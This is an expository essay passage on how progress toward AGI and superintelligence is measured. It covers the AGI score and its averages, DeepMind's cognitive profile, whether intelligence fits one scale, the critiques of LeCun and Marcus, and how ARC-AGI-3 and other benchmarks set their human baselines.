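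Anyone can check the definition. It specifies tasks without tying them to one fixed set of questions, so testers can use the best tests available at the time, and companies cannot simply train a model on the answers. However, people grade the results by hand and may disagree. The points are also coarse. GPT-5 got zero on avoiding made-up facts, which can't mean that everything it recalled was false, and its memory storage score is "near 0%" in the text but zero in the table.

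The results on Hendrycks and colleagues' project website are for the same two models. Companies have released stronger models since GPT-5, so the 57% score from 2025 is a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. The score also doesn't indicate how soon a model will reach 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that was unlikely within a year because problems such as continual learning were still unsolved.

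### One profile, several totals

GPT-5's total of 57% means it was a little more than halfway to AGI only if strengths can make up for weaknesses. In an ordinary average they can, so a perfect mathematician with no memory gets the same total as someone who is mediocre at both.

Written as fractions, GPT-5's ten scores are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Their ordinary average is 0.57. Their geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product, is zero because one of the scores is zero. GPT-4's geometric mean is also zero, so by this measure GPT-5 made no progress over GPT-4.

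The geometric mean can depend heavily on how abilities are divided. Hendrycks and colleagues count memory storage and memory retrieval as two of their ten abilities. If they had combined them into a single ability, long-term memory, GPT-5 would have scored 0.2 on it. The model's ordinary average would have risen slightly, to 61%, and its geometric mean would have risen from zero to 54%.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposed a compromise between these averages. He argues that a general intelligence must be adequate at everything essential, because abilities depend on one another. In people, poor working memory holds back reasoning, and in engineering the weakest component often limits the whole machine. His measure starts from a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

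M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and the smaller p is, the more a low score pulls down the average. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean. For a system with only two abilities, scored 1 and 0.25, the three averages are 0.625, 0.5 and 0.4.

Fourati doesn't choose a single value of p. He averages over all of them from −1 to 1:

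coherence-based score = ½ × ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the total in the published table, which makes little difference.) The scores still show progress between the two models, but GPT-5 now looks about a quarter of the way to AGI.

Because the calculation can't use zeros as they are, Fourati replaces each one with one millionth. He describes this value as too small to affect the abilities themselves, but it does affect the averages. GPT-5's geometric mean is 16% instead of zero, and would be about 8% if zeros were replaced with one billionth. The final score changes less, dropping by only about one point with the smaller number.

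The coherence-based score is very sensitive to the difference between no memory and a trace of it. If GPT-5 had earned 1% of the marks for memory storage, with its other published scores unchanged, its coherence-based score would rise from about 23% to about 36%. Hand grading is far too rough to distinguish 0% from 1%, especially when the original text says "near 0%". Fourati treats large gains from fixing the weakest ability as a strength of the measure, and shows a similar effect with a hypothetical successor whose memory reaches 30%, but gains that large are hard to defend when the improvement is so small.

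He also compares the scores with outside tests. GPT-5 got between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of visual puzzles, depending on the version, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 got about 6% on a difficult reasoning test, close to its 7%. This is weak support because there are only two models, and the percentage of puzzles solved measures something different from the percentage of the way to AGI, so the two need not match.

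GPT-5's profile fits poorly with the idea that the weakest ability limits the rest, since it had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but none for memory storage. Running a laboratory requires remembering what happened last week, but proving a theorem in one sitting doesn't, so no single average can be right for both jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. In their example, a system that scores 90% overall but has no memory storage would be seriously impaired.

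Averages are unsuitable for measuring superintelligence, because a machine has to meet a threshold in virtually every domain. The natural summary is something like Chojecki's coverage, the share of domains in which it does. GPT-5 reached full marks in two of ten abilities, which gives a coverage of 20%, and full marks represent only the level of a well-educated adult.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

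A tester could avoid the problem by reporting a profile of scores without combining them into a total. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed this in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

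The newer framework's list overlaps with the AGI score's but divides abilities differently. Mathematics makes up a tenth of the AGI score, while the newer framework treats mathematical reasoning as one of several kinds of reasoning. It also lists learning and metacognition as separate faculties. It leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, although Burnell and colleagues want testers to record it everywhere.

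To test a system, researchers first give it a broad set of tasks for each faculty, using questions it cannot have seen in training, and an independent party checks the results. They then give the same tasks under the same conditions to a large sample of people, which should represent adults with at least a high-school education or its equivalent. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system beats in each faculty, and the ten percentages form its profile.

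Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles across ten faculties. A system below the sample median in one or more faculties would probably struggle in some ordinary situations. A system above the median in all ten should do well at many real tasks. The third profile is a system at the 99th percentile in all ten.

They considered a stronger requirement for the third profile, that the system match or beat the highest human score in each faculty. They decided against it because the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to work out. In a sample of 1,000 people, the 99th percentile lies around the tenth-best score, and testing another 1,000 would probably move it very little. The maximum is the score of one person, who may have been lucky that day, and it tends to rise as the sample grows, so the same system could pass with a small sample and fail with a large one.

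A system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties would be broader than almost any person, because hardly anyone is in the top 1% for memory, planning, social skill and the seven others at once. Yet it could be much less capable than specialists in their own fields. Very few adults in the top 1% for mathematics could follow a research seminar in number theory. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample captures the full range of human ability and that a 99th-percentile result in every faculty would need further scrutiny.

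Their method also differs from the AGI score in what it counts as part of the system. They recommend testing a model together with its built-in tools, and they accept any form of memory that keeps track of information. A model that wrote notes to itself in a file could therefore do well on memory, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues might regard the file as another contortion. But Burnell and colleagues don't count looking up a historical date online as memory, because it only shows that the model can search. They also say that the people a model is compared with should have the same tools.

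So far this is a plan for measurement, and the published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that existing benchmarks leave large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so four of the ten faculties are hard to test properly. They also expect future systems to have abilities that fit none of the ten.

### Physical and social skill

All these lists have to separate cognitive abilities from physical ones. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure cognition, though they do give a point for moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. Levels of AGI counts only non-physical tasks as evidence of generality. The newer Google DeepMind framework includes controlling a body or robot under "generation", but leaves touch and smell for later.

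The Yale Review's essay challenges this line. Mitchell observes that most of the field has treated bodies, inner drives and engagement with the world as irrelevant to intelligence. People learn by acting on the world and caring about the result, while language models learn mainly by predicting text. She takes their strange errors as evidence that any internal picture they have of the world is unlike ours. This gives a reason to doubt that a list of purely mental abilities covers everything that matters for mental work. It doesn't prove that a machine needs a body, since better training on text and video might remove the errors.

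AI systems do much worse on physical tasks than on mental ones. Stanford HAI reports that robots succeed at only 12% of household tasks. According to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, the figure comes from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 household activities, on which the best team fully completed 12.4% of tasks. On RLBench, a more controlled test in simulation, the best method reached 89.4%. The two benchmarks use different tasks and rules, so the gap between their scores doesn't only reflect the difference between a laboratory and a home.

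Physical skill is also uneven. Driving in San Francisco, for example, has proved easier to automate than tidying a kitchen. In a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain found that companies already use robots commercially for navigation, including food deliveries in several cities, but not for most industrial and household work. Stanford HAI reports that Waymo's driverless cars make about 450,000 trips a week in five American cities, though such services mostly run in places with good weather and with people ready to help remotely.

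Whether a robot's failure at kitchen work counts against superintelligence depends on why it fails. If its hands are too clumsy for any mind to use, the problem is hardware, which Bostrom's phrase "cognitive performance" arguably excludes. If a person could finish the job by operating the same robot remotely, the problem is perception, planning or control, which are harder to exclude. A success rate of 12% doesn't distinguish these cases. If all physical work counts as a domain of interest, current AI is a long way from superintelligence, however well it does at mathematics. Excluding all physical work would make the robot's failures irrelevant, but would also require explaining why surgery and laboratory work don't count.

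Social skill is clearly a mental ability, but measures of AI progress give it very different weights. In the AGI score, understanding what other people believe is worth 2 points out of 100, and other social skills are included under common sense and reading faces in images. None of the listed tests covers negotiation, so a system could score close to 100% and still be useless at settling a dispute. Burnell and colleagues make social cognition one of their ten faculties and include cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception in it. A social weakness that lowered the AGI score by only a few points would therefore be conspicuous in their profile of the same system.

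### The ceiling at human level

These scales can show where a system falls short of people, but not how far it surpasses them.

| Scale | Highest possible result | What that result means |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | level 5, general | better than every individual person |
| AGI score | 100% | equal to a highly proficient, well-educated adult |
| Coherence-based score | 100% | the same, with no weak ability |
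| Jaggedness profile | z of 3 on every task | about the top 0.1% of the comparison group |
| Cognitive profile | 100% in all ten faculties | better than everyone in the sample |

The limit is strictest in the AGI score, because no ability can earn more than 10 points. A machine that read ten thousand times as fast as a person would get one point for reading speed, the same as GPT-4, although a lead of that size is what Bostrom meant by a speed superintelligence. A system that scores 100% might only match a well-educated adult, or it might outperform every scientist alive. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the scale to measure progress toward AGI, and they list superintelligence separately under Bostrom's definition, so this is more a limit on how others can use the scale than a mistake.

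The ceiling also affects systems that score below 100%. GPT-5 already had 10 out of 10 for mathematics in 2025, the same score that the models with perfect Olympiad results in 2026 would get. If OpenAI had only made GPT-5 better at mathematics than any human, its AGI score would have stayed at 57%, whereas the ability to remember simple information from the day before could have raised it.

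## Whether intelligence can be placed on one scale

People who ask how far today's models are from superintelligence usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Intelligence is a quantity, so one mind can have more of it than another.
2. Humans and current AI models both have some of it.
3. A superintelligence would have much more of it.
4. There is therefore a distance between current models and superintelligence.

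Critics have disputed each of the premises. Even if the premises are true, they don't establish the distances that the conclusion requires, because a ranking doesn't show how far apart things are. The finishing order of a race, for example, doesn't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute.

### Abilities without a ladder

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly rejected the idea that intelligence is a quantity. He objected to charts that treat intelligence like loudness, from a small animal at the quiet end to a genius at the loud end. If intelligence were like that, zoologists could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus, but they have no measure for doing so. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, but it is much worse than people at most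 other things. Kelly concluded that minds differ in kind and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

Three invented AI systems show how much of this is right. Suppose testers score each one out of 10 on four abilities.

| | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Programming | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Memory | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Negotiation | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Total, all abilities weighted equally | 22 | 24 | 35 |
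| Total, mathematics and programming counted twice | 39 | 34 | 54 |

Birch is ahead of Ash by 2 points if all four abilities count equally, but Ash is ahead by 5 if mathematics and programming count twice. The scores don't determine which weights are correct, so neither system is simply more intelligent than the other. Cedar beats both at all four abilities, so it ranks first whatever the weights are. Mathematicians call an ordering like this, in which only some pairs can be ranked, a partial order.

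Kelly's conclusion therefore goes too far. A superintelligence on Bostrom's definition would be in roughly Cedar's position compared with people, apart from the few exceptions that "virtually all" allows. It makes sense to call it smarter than humans even if there is no single scale. Some existing systems can be ranked this way too. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' table, so it was ahead on that list however anyone weights the abilities.

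The objection weakens claims about distance much more. With equal weights, Birch is 11 points short of Cedar and Ash is 13 short, so Birch is closer. If mathematics and programming count twice, Ash is 15 points short and Birch is 20 short. Two people could agree that only Cedar is superintelligent and still disagree about which of the other two is closer. Current models and humans compare in much the same way as Ash and Birch.

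Kelly also doubted that anything like Cedar could exist. He argued that engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised machine would. He pointed out that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. But these trade-offs apply to a fixed budget, and a company that spends ten times as much on computing can improve several abilities at once. A superintelligence could also be a large collection of specialised programs and another program that chooses between them, which would avoid the trade-off but require more hardware.

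### How wide the human range is

Bostrom and Yudkowsky draw intelligence as a line, but they think people misread it because people mostly compare themselves with one another. In *My Childhood Role Model* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky writes that in everyday life the scale seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. His own chart places a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left-hand end, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. He places the village idiot and Einstein so close together because all human brains have the same parts and differ only by small adjustments, while a chimpanzee's brain differs from both of theirs by much more.

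If the chart is right, a machine that reached the level of an ordinary adult would need to improve only slightly to surpass every human. It could then have much further to go to reach superintelligence. When Yudkowsky showed the chart at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far off to the right.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects evidence for Hofstadter's view. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. Chess programs took about forty years to climb from a modest amateur's rating of 1300 to the world champion's 2800. Similar brains don't imply similar performance, just as runners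 have bodies of nearly identical design, yet the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones.

Yudkowsky is comparing brain designs, though, and most of this evidence concerns performance. Both sides can be right, because the width of the human range depends on the units. Suppose a mouse scores 1, a chimpanzee 10, an ordinary adult 19 and Einstein 20. The gap between the two people is then a twentieth of the line from zero to Einstein. If we replace each score n with 2ⁿ, the order and the abilities being scored stay the same, but the ordinary adult is now at 524,288 and Einstein at 1,048,576, so the gap fills half the line.

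Choosing between the two versions requires a unit of measurement from outside the chart. AI Impacts suggests using the effort required to build a machine at each level, but doubts that differences between people reveal much about that effort. Harmful mutations are enough to make some brains work worse than others, and a machine may be very hard to improve even if it is easy to damage.

Yudkowsky is still right that people are unlikely to be at the top of the scale. He points out that people need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper, and that the human brain evolved for hunting and arguing over meat. Kelly asked why humans could not be the limit of intelligence. We could be at the limit in some abilities, but it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had reached it in all of them. Yudkowsky's chart is not evidence of how far above us intelligence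 could go, because he drew that part of the line freehand.

### Universal intelligence

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued in 2017 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. On this view, humans and octopuses are each good at the problems that come with being their own species.

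Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that the theorem treats all possible worlds equally, and that nearly all of them have no patterns. In such a world, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row is no more likely than before to land heads again. Our world does have patterns, and some methods find more of them than others.

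He illustrates this with ways of predicting a coin. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73% is perfect for one biased coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession uses the past flips instead. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2) on the next flip, so four heads and no tails gives 5/6. Its predictions eventually approach the bias of any coin, including the 73% one. But if heads and tails strictly alternate, they stay near 50%, even though a person would spot the pattern. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible computer program, would find any pattern that a fairly short program can produce.

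Each predictor in this series does nearly as well as the one before it, given enough flips, and also copes with new kinds of sequence. One mind can therefore be more general than another in a sense that doesn't depend on a list of human skills. This ordering is only partial, because two predictors that each spotted patterns the other missed could not be ranked against each other, just as Ash and Birch could not.

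The Legg-Hutter score, which Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 under the name universal intelligence, ranks every pair by giving each agent a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ,π)

- π is the agent, a rule that picks the next action on the basis of everything the agent has seen and done so far.
- μ is an environment, a program that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. A maze or a game of chess could be one.
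- V(μ,π) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit halves it, so simple environments count for more.
- Σ means that these weighted rewards are added up over all computable environments.
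- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the score.

A toy version with three environments shows how the formula ranks Ash and Birch. The programs are absurdly short to keep the numbers simple.

| Environment | K(μ) | Weight | Ash's reward | Birch's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a number sequence | 1 | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Escaping from a maze | 2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Bargaining with another player | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

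Ash scores 0.45 + 0.125 + 0.025 = 0.60, and Birch scores 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.1125, or about 0.46. Ash is more intelligent in this small example because it does best in the environment that takes the least code to describe.

Hutter had also described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It considers every computable environment it might be in and initially gives simpler ones more credence. It updates these beliefs as observations come in and always takes the action with the highest expected long-run reward. It explores when the information is likely to increase its later reward, and stops when it is sure enough. Another agent may score higher in a particular environment, but none can have a higher weighted average score across all of them.

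Nobody can calculate the score. To know K(μ), a tester would have to know that no shorter program produces the same environment. Some shorter programs run for a very long time and others run forever, and no general method can tell them apart, so the tester can only find upper limits on K(μ). AIXI is also incomputable. Programs can approximate it, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains. They also point out that AIXI is a method of learning, so it should be compared with a model's whole design and training procedure. A finished model such as GPT-5 has already learned from much of the internet, so a fair comparison would require AIXI to start from the same data.

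A deeper problem is that K(μ) depends on the reference machine, because programs have different lengths in different programming languages. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026), which uses a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity to set test questions, explains that switching machines changes the value by no more than a fixed amount. But that amount can be as large as the length of a program that translates between the two machines, and each bit of difference can double or halve a weight.

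In the toy example, suppose another machine has a one-bit instruction for bargaining but needs three bits for number sequences. Ash's score falls to about 0.34 and Birch's rises to 0.65, so a change of two bits reverses their ranking.

Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that for any computable agent, however foolish, some reference machine brings its score on Legg and Hutter's formula as close as you like to the maximum. They also proved that if all computable environments count and none is given a weight, no agent is ahead of any other, because whatever an agent does, some environment rewards exactly that. This is the partial-order objection in its most general form. The formula avoids it by assigning weights, but the weights depend on a choice of machine that the theory leaves open. One possible defence is to choose a simple, ordinary machine, though there is no agreed test of which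 machines are ordinary.

Legg and Hutter co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, yet the paper makes only modest use of their measure. Genewein and colleagues say that their use of the score is "not literal". They assign no score to any model, person or organisation, and use the theory only to support their idea of a continuum. The theory shows that intelligence can be defined as a single number without contradiction, but it provides no way to place a current model on that continuum. They also suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could count only tasks of current and future human interest. This would be closer to what people mean by superintelligence, but somebody would again have to draw up a list of tasks.

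### The common factor in benchmark scores

Researchers can also look for a single scale in test results. Psychologists have done this since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed a general ability, g, to explain this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether g is a real feature of the brain or only a convenient summary of the scores.

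The same statistics work on AI models, with benchmarks in place of tests and models in place of people. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls this analogy mathematical rather than cognitive. One common method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. With five benchmarks, the sum would capture all of the variation if a model's score on one determined its scores on the other four, and only about a fifth if the scores were uncorrelated.

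Four analyses suggest that a single number can predict a good deal about how a model will do on most tests. Krakauer found that one component captured 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a factor analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks, put the share at 75%, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) put it at almost 70%. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it was about half. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the methods differ and a handful of similar benchmarks will give a higher share than a large and varied set.

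Part of the agreement between benchmarks arises because newer AI models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Similarly, among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet read better because they are older. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and warned that a wide spread of release dates raises such figures. Krakauer tried to correct for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only how far each model was above or below it. The common factor's share fell only from 90% to 77%. But the correction doesn't remove the effect of model size, so a large model and a cheaper, smaller version released on the same day will still differ on nearly every test.

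The variation that the common factor doesn't explain is harder to interpret. Epoch's second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and GPT-5 was at the opposite end. The component seems to reflect what Anthropic chose to work on more than a basic division of the mind. Krakauer found a different split, which separated difficult reasoning from routine arithmetic and short programs. He also reports that the common factor's share fell from 92% to 64% between two generations of models. That would suggest models are becoming more specialised, but the later generation in that comparison consisted of only four models.

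Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a company that improves it makes its model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, which improve together because customers want them all and companies pay to develop them. Both worlds would produce nearly the same table of scores. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on programming didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. Companies' heavy spending on specialised training data is probably better evidence, although they might spend as much in a deep world if the data happened to help with everything.

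If different abilities are linked at a deep level, a model that kept improving at mathematics would also become better at diplomacy, and one scale would fairly describe its progress toward superintelligence. If the link is contingent on what companies choose to work on, the scale only reflects how evenly they have spread their efforts so far.

Even a strong common factor among AI models would not show that people belong on the same scale. If they did, the same tests would usually be easy for both groups. But nearly all adults can read an analogue clock and hardly any could win a medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, while Stanford's survey found roughly the reverse among AI models. A single number for ability cannot predict both patterns.

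A common factor also cannot reveal weaknesses that all the models share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores do not vary, so the test drops out of the analysis. The factor would look just as strong even if superintelligence required the missing ability.

Future systems may not show the same correlations between abilities either. Unlike Spearman's human subjects, AI models are designed, and Krakauer points out that companies build each one to improve on the last, train it on much the same text as their competitors use, and tune it for benchmarks they know about. The correlations describe models built this way. A system built differently could be brilliant at biology and poor at programming, and nobody could predict that from the existing data.

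### Whether language models are on the path

Even if intelligence can be placed on one scale and current models are some way along it, they might be unable to go much further. A balloon can rise to about 40 km, 40% of the way to the usual boundary of space at 100 km, but even a better balloon will never get there because it needs air to float in. Several prominent researchers think language models have a similar limit.

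Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, maintains that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, let alone superintelligence. He argues that text contains only a small part of what a child learns by watching and handling things, and that a system trained mainly on text lacks a proper model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He wants to build systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, is more concerned with reliability. He argues that language models make up facts and fail unpredictably because they imitate patterns without properly understanding the rules behind them, and he would combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. If either is right, a model's score today could be a real achievement without being progress towards superintelligence.

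Recent results count against the cruder versions of this view. In the current edition of their report, Genewein and colleagues list several, including a proof about a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, and software patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system. Such work is hard to explain as repetition of the training text. It is easier to reconcile with what LeCun and Marcus actually say, because proofs and programs are made of symbols, a computer can often check them, and neither requires a system to remember events from last month or handle a physical object.

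Another reply is that human writing need not limit what a model can do. The first version of AlphaGo started from records of games between people. Less than two years later, as Yudkowsky pointed out to Chollet in the MIRI essay, AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch in three days by playing against itself, and became vastly better than any human. Companies now also train language models partly by trial and error, rewarding them for correct answers. This can take a model beyond its human examples wherever a computer can check the answer. It helps much less with running a government or judging a novel, where people disagree about what a good answer is or have to wait years to find out.

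Genewein and colleagues also offer a theoretical reply based on AIXI. A language model learns to predict the next word, and a system that predicts text well can also compress it, because it needs to store only what it fails to predict. Solomonoff induction, AIXI's predictor, is the ideal form of such prediction and could in principle do most of what AIXI does. Training ever larger models on ever more varied data would then roughly approximate this ideal, and engineers could add planning. Genewein and colleagues conclude that today's methods might reach ASI without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle, but call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

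That caution seems right, because an argument about unlimited data and computing doesn't show how much of either a real system would need, and the answer might be more than anyone could supply. The paper lists continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as practical weaknesses of today's models, and this list overlaps a good deal with LeCun's complaints.

Companies might keep improving their models even if there is no general ability to build on. Epoch AI sees no obvious limit, even in that case, to adding training data for one skill after another, as long as growth and investment continue to fund it. Each gain would then need its own training data. This might produce a system that matches people at an enormous range of work. Going far beyond them at everything would be harder, because many skills would have no examples of better-than-human work to train on.

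The dispute is also partly about words. LeCun's objections apply most clearly to a model that only predicts text, but current systems already combine a language model with images, search, software tools and training by reward. If engineers gave such a system a working long-term memory and it then outperformed every human organisation, LeCun could fairly say that it had needed a new idea, even though his opponents could fairly still call it a language model.

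## What a benchmark score says about the remaining distance

LeCun and Marcus both name particular abilities they think language models lack. A benchmark can test such claims. For example, if models cannot work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, they should do badly on a set of unfamiliar games. Since 2025, models have gone from almost no marks to almost full marks on several tests that specialists designed to be hard for them. How much of the distance to superintelligence those gains cover depends on the tests' content and scoring.

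### How designers build a benchmark

A benchmark can show how a model compares with people only if it has a human baseline, the measured score of a sample of people on the same tasks. The ARC-AGI series, from the ARC Prize Foundation that Chollet co-founded, shows how much work it takes to build such a test. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, so he tries to exclude anything a model could have memorised from his tests.

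ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) consist of puzzles on coloured grids. The test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A typical puzzle takes people about 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1 and about five minutes in ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal.

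The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how the designers kept out games that a player could win without understanding them. They banned letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that general knowledge would not help. A player pressing buttons at random should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except on the easy opening levels. The designers also checked that the games differed from one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined.

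Only 25 of the games are public, and these are easier than the rest. The foundation uses 55 secret games to test commercial models and another 55 for its annual contest.

### What "humans can solve 100%" means

For the human baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game. A game could go into the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt, and the designers revised games that didn't meet this standard. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two in ten people solved each one, and a typical person might not solve them all.

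A model's score depends on how many moves it needs. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of moves the model took, then:

level score = (the smaller of 1.15 and h ÷ a)²

If people need 10 moves and the model needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the score for a whole game can't exceed 100%.

The baseline h is roughly the median number of moves among people who completed the level. It excludes everyone who got stuck, so full marks represent a typical successful player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The commentator Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that humans reliably score above 90%. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score because it was defending its own model's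 score of 38%. But a human average well below 100% is plausible under the scoring rule, because a player who needs 1.4 times the baseline number of moves gets about half marks.

The baseline has also changed. At the launch in March it was the second-best of the ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The April revision of the foundation's paper uses the median player instead. This makes little difference to a model scoring below 1%, but it can matter a lot near the top. If the second-best player took 20 moves on a level and the median player took 30, a model that took 25 would get 64% under the old rule and full marks under the new one.

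### From launch to later results

| Test | Launch | Tasks | Human baseline | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 500 software repairs | none | 33% | 80.9% (November 2025) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | about 2,500 exam questions | none | below 10% | 37.5% (November 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | grid puzzles | over 400 untrained people | 10–18% (GPT-5) | 90.4% (July 2026) |
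| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 50 problems, later 43 | none | about 5% | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 135 games | ten people per game | 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) |

The winner of the foundation's 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize reported a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.5, the best commercial model at the time. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

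Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%. Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%, and in July Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Alberto had extrapolated the trend and predicted that models would saturate the test by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, saturated it under one set of conditions but fell well short under another.

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems by professional mathematicians. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of them at launch. Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had managed. Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

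Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, contains specialist questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nobody could be expert in all of them, so a single person's score would not mean much. Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools in November 2025, and later models have almost certainly done better.

SWE-bench Verified tests models on real bugs from open-source software. The model receives a description of the bug and the program's code, then writes a fix, which automated tests check. When OpenAI published this version of the benchmark in 2024, its GPT-4o solved 33% of the problems. About fifteen months later, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5.

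Three of these five tests have no human baseline, so even a perfect score on them wouldn't show how far a model is ahead of a particular group of people. A mathematician who wrote a Tier 4 problem can presumably solve it, but that doesn't show how many of the others they could solve, or how long it would take them.

### One model, two scores

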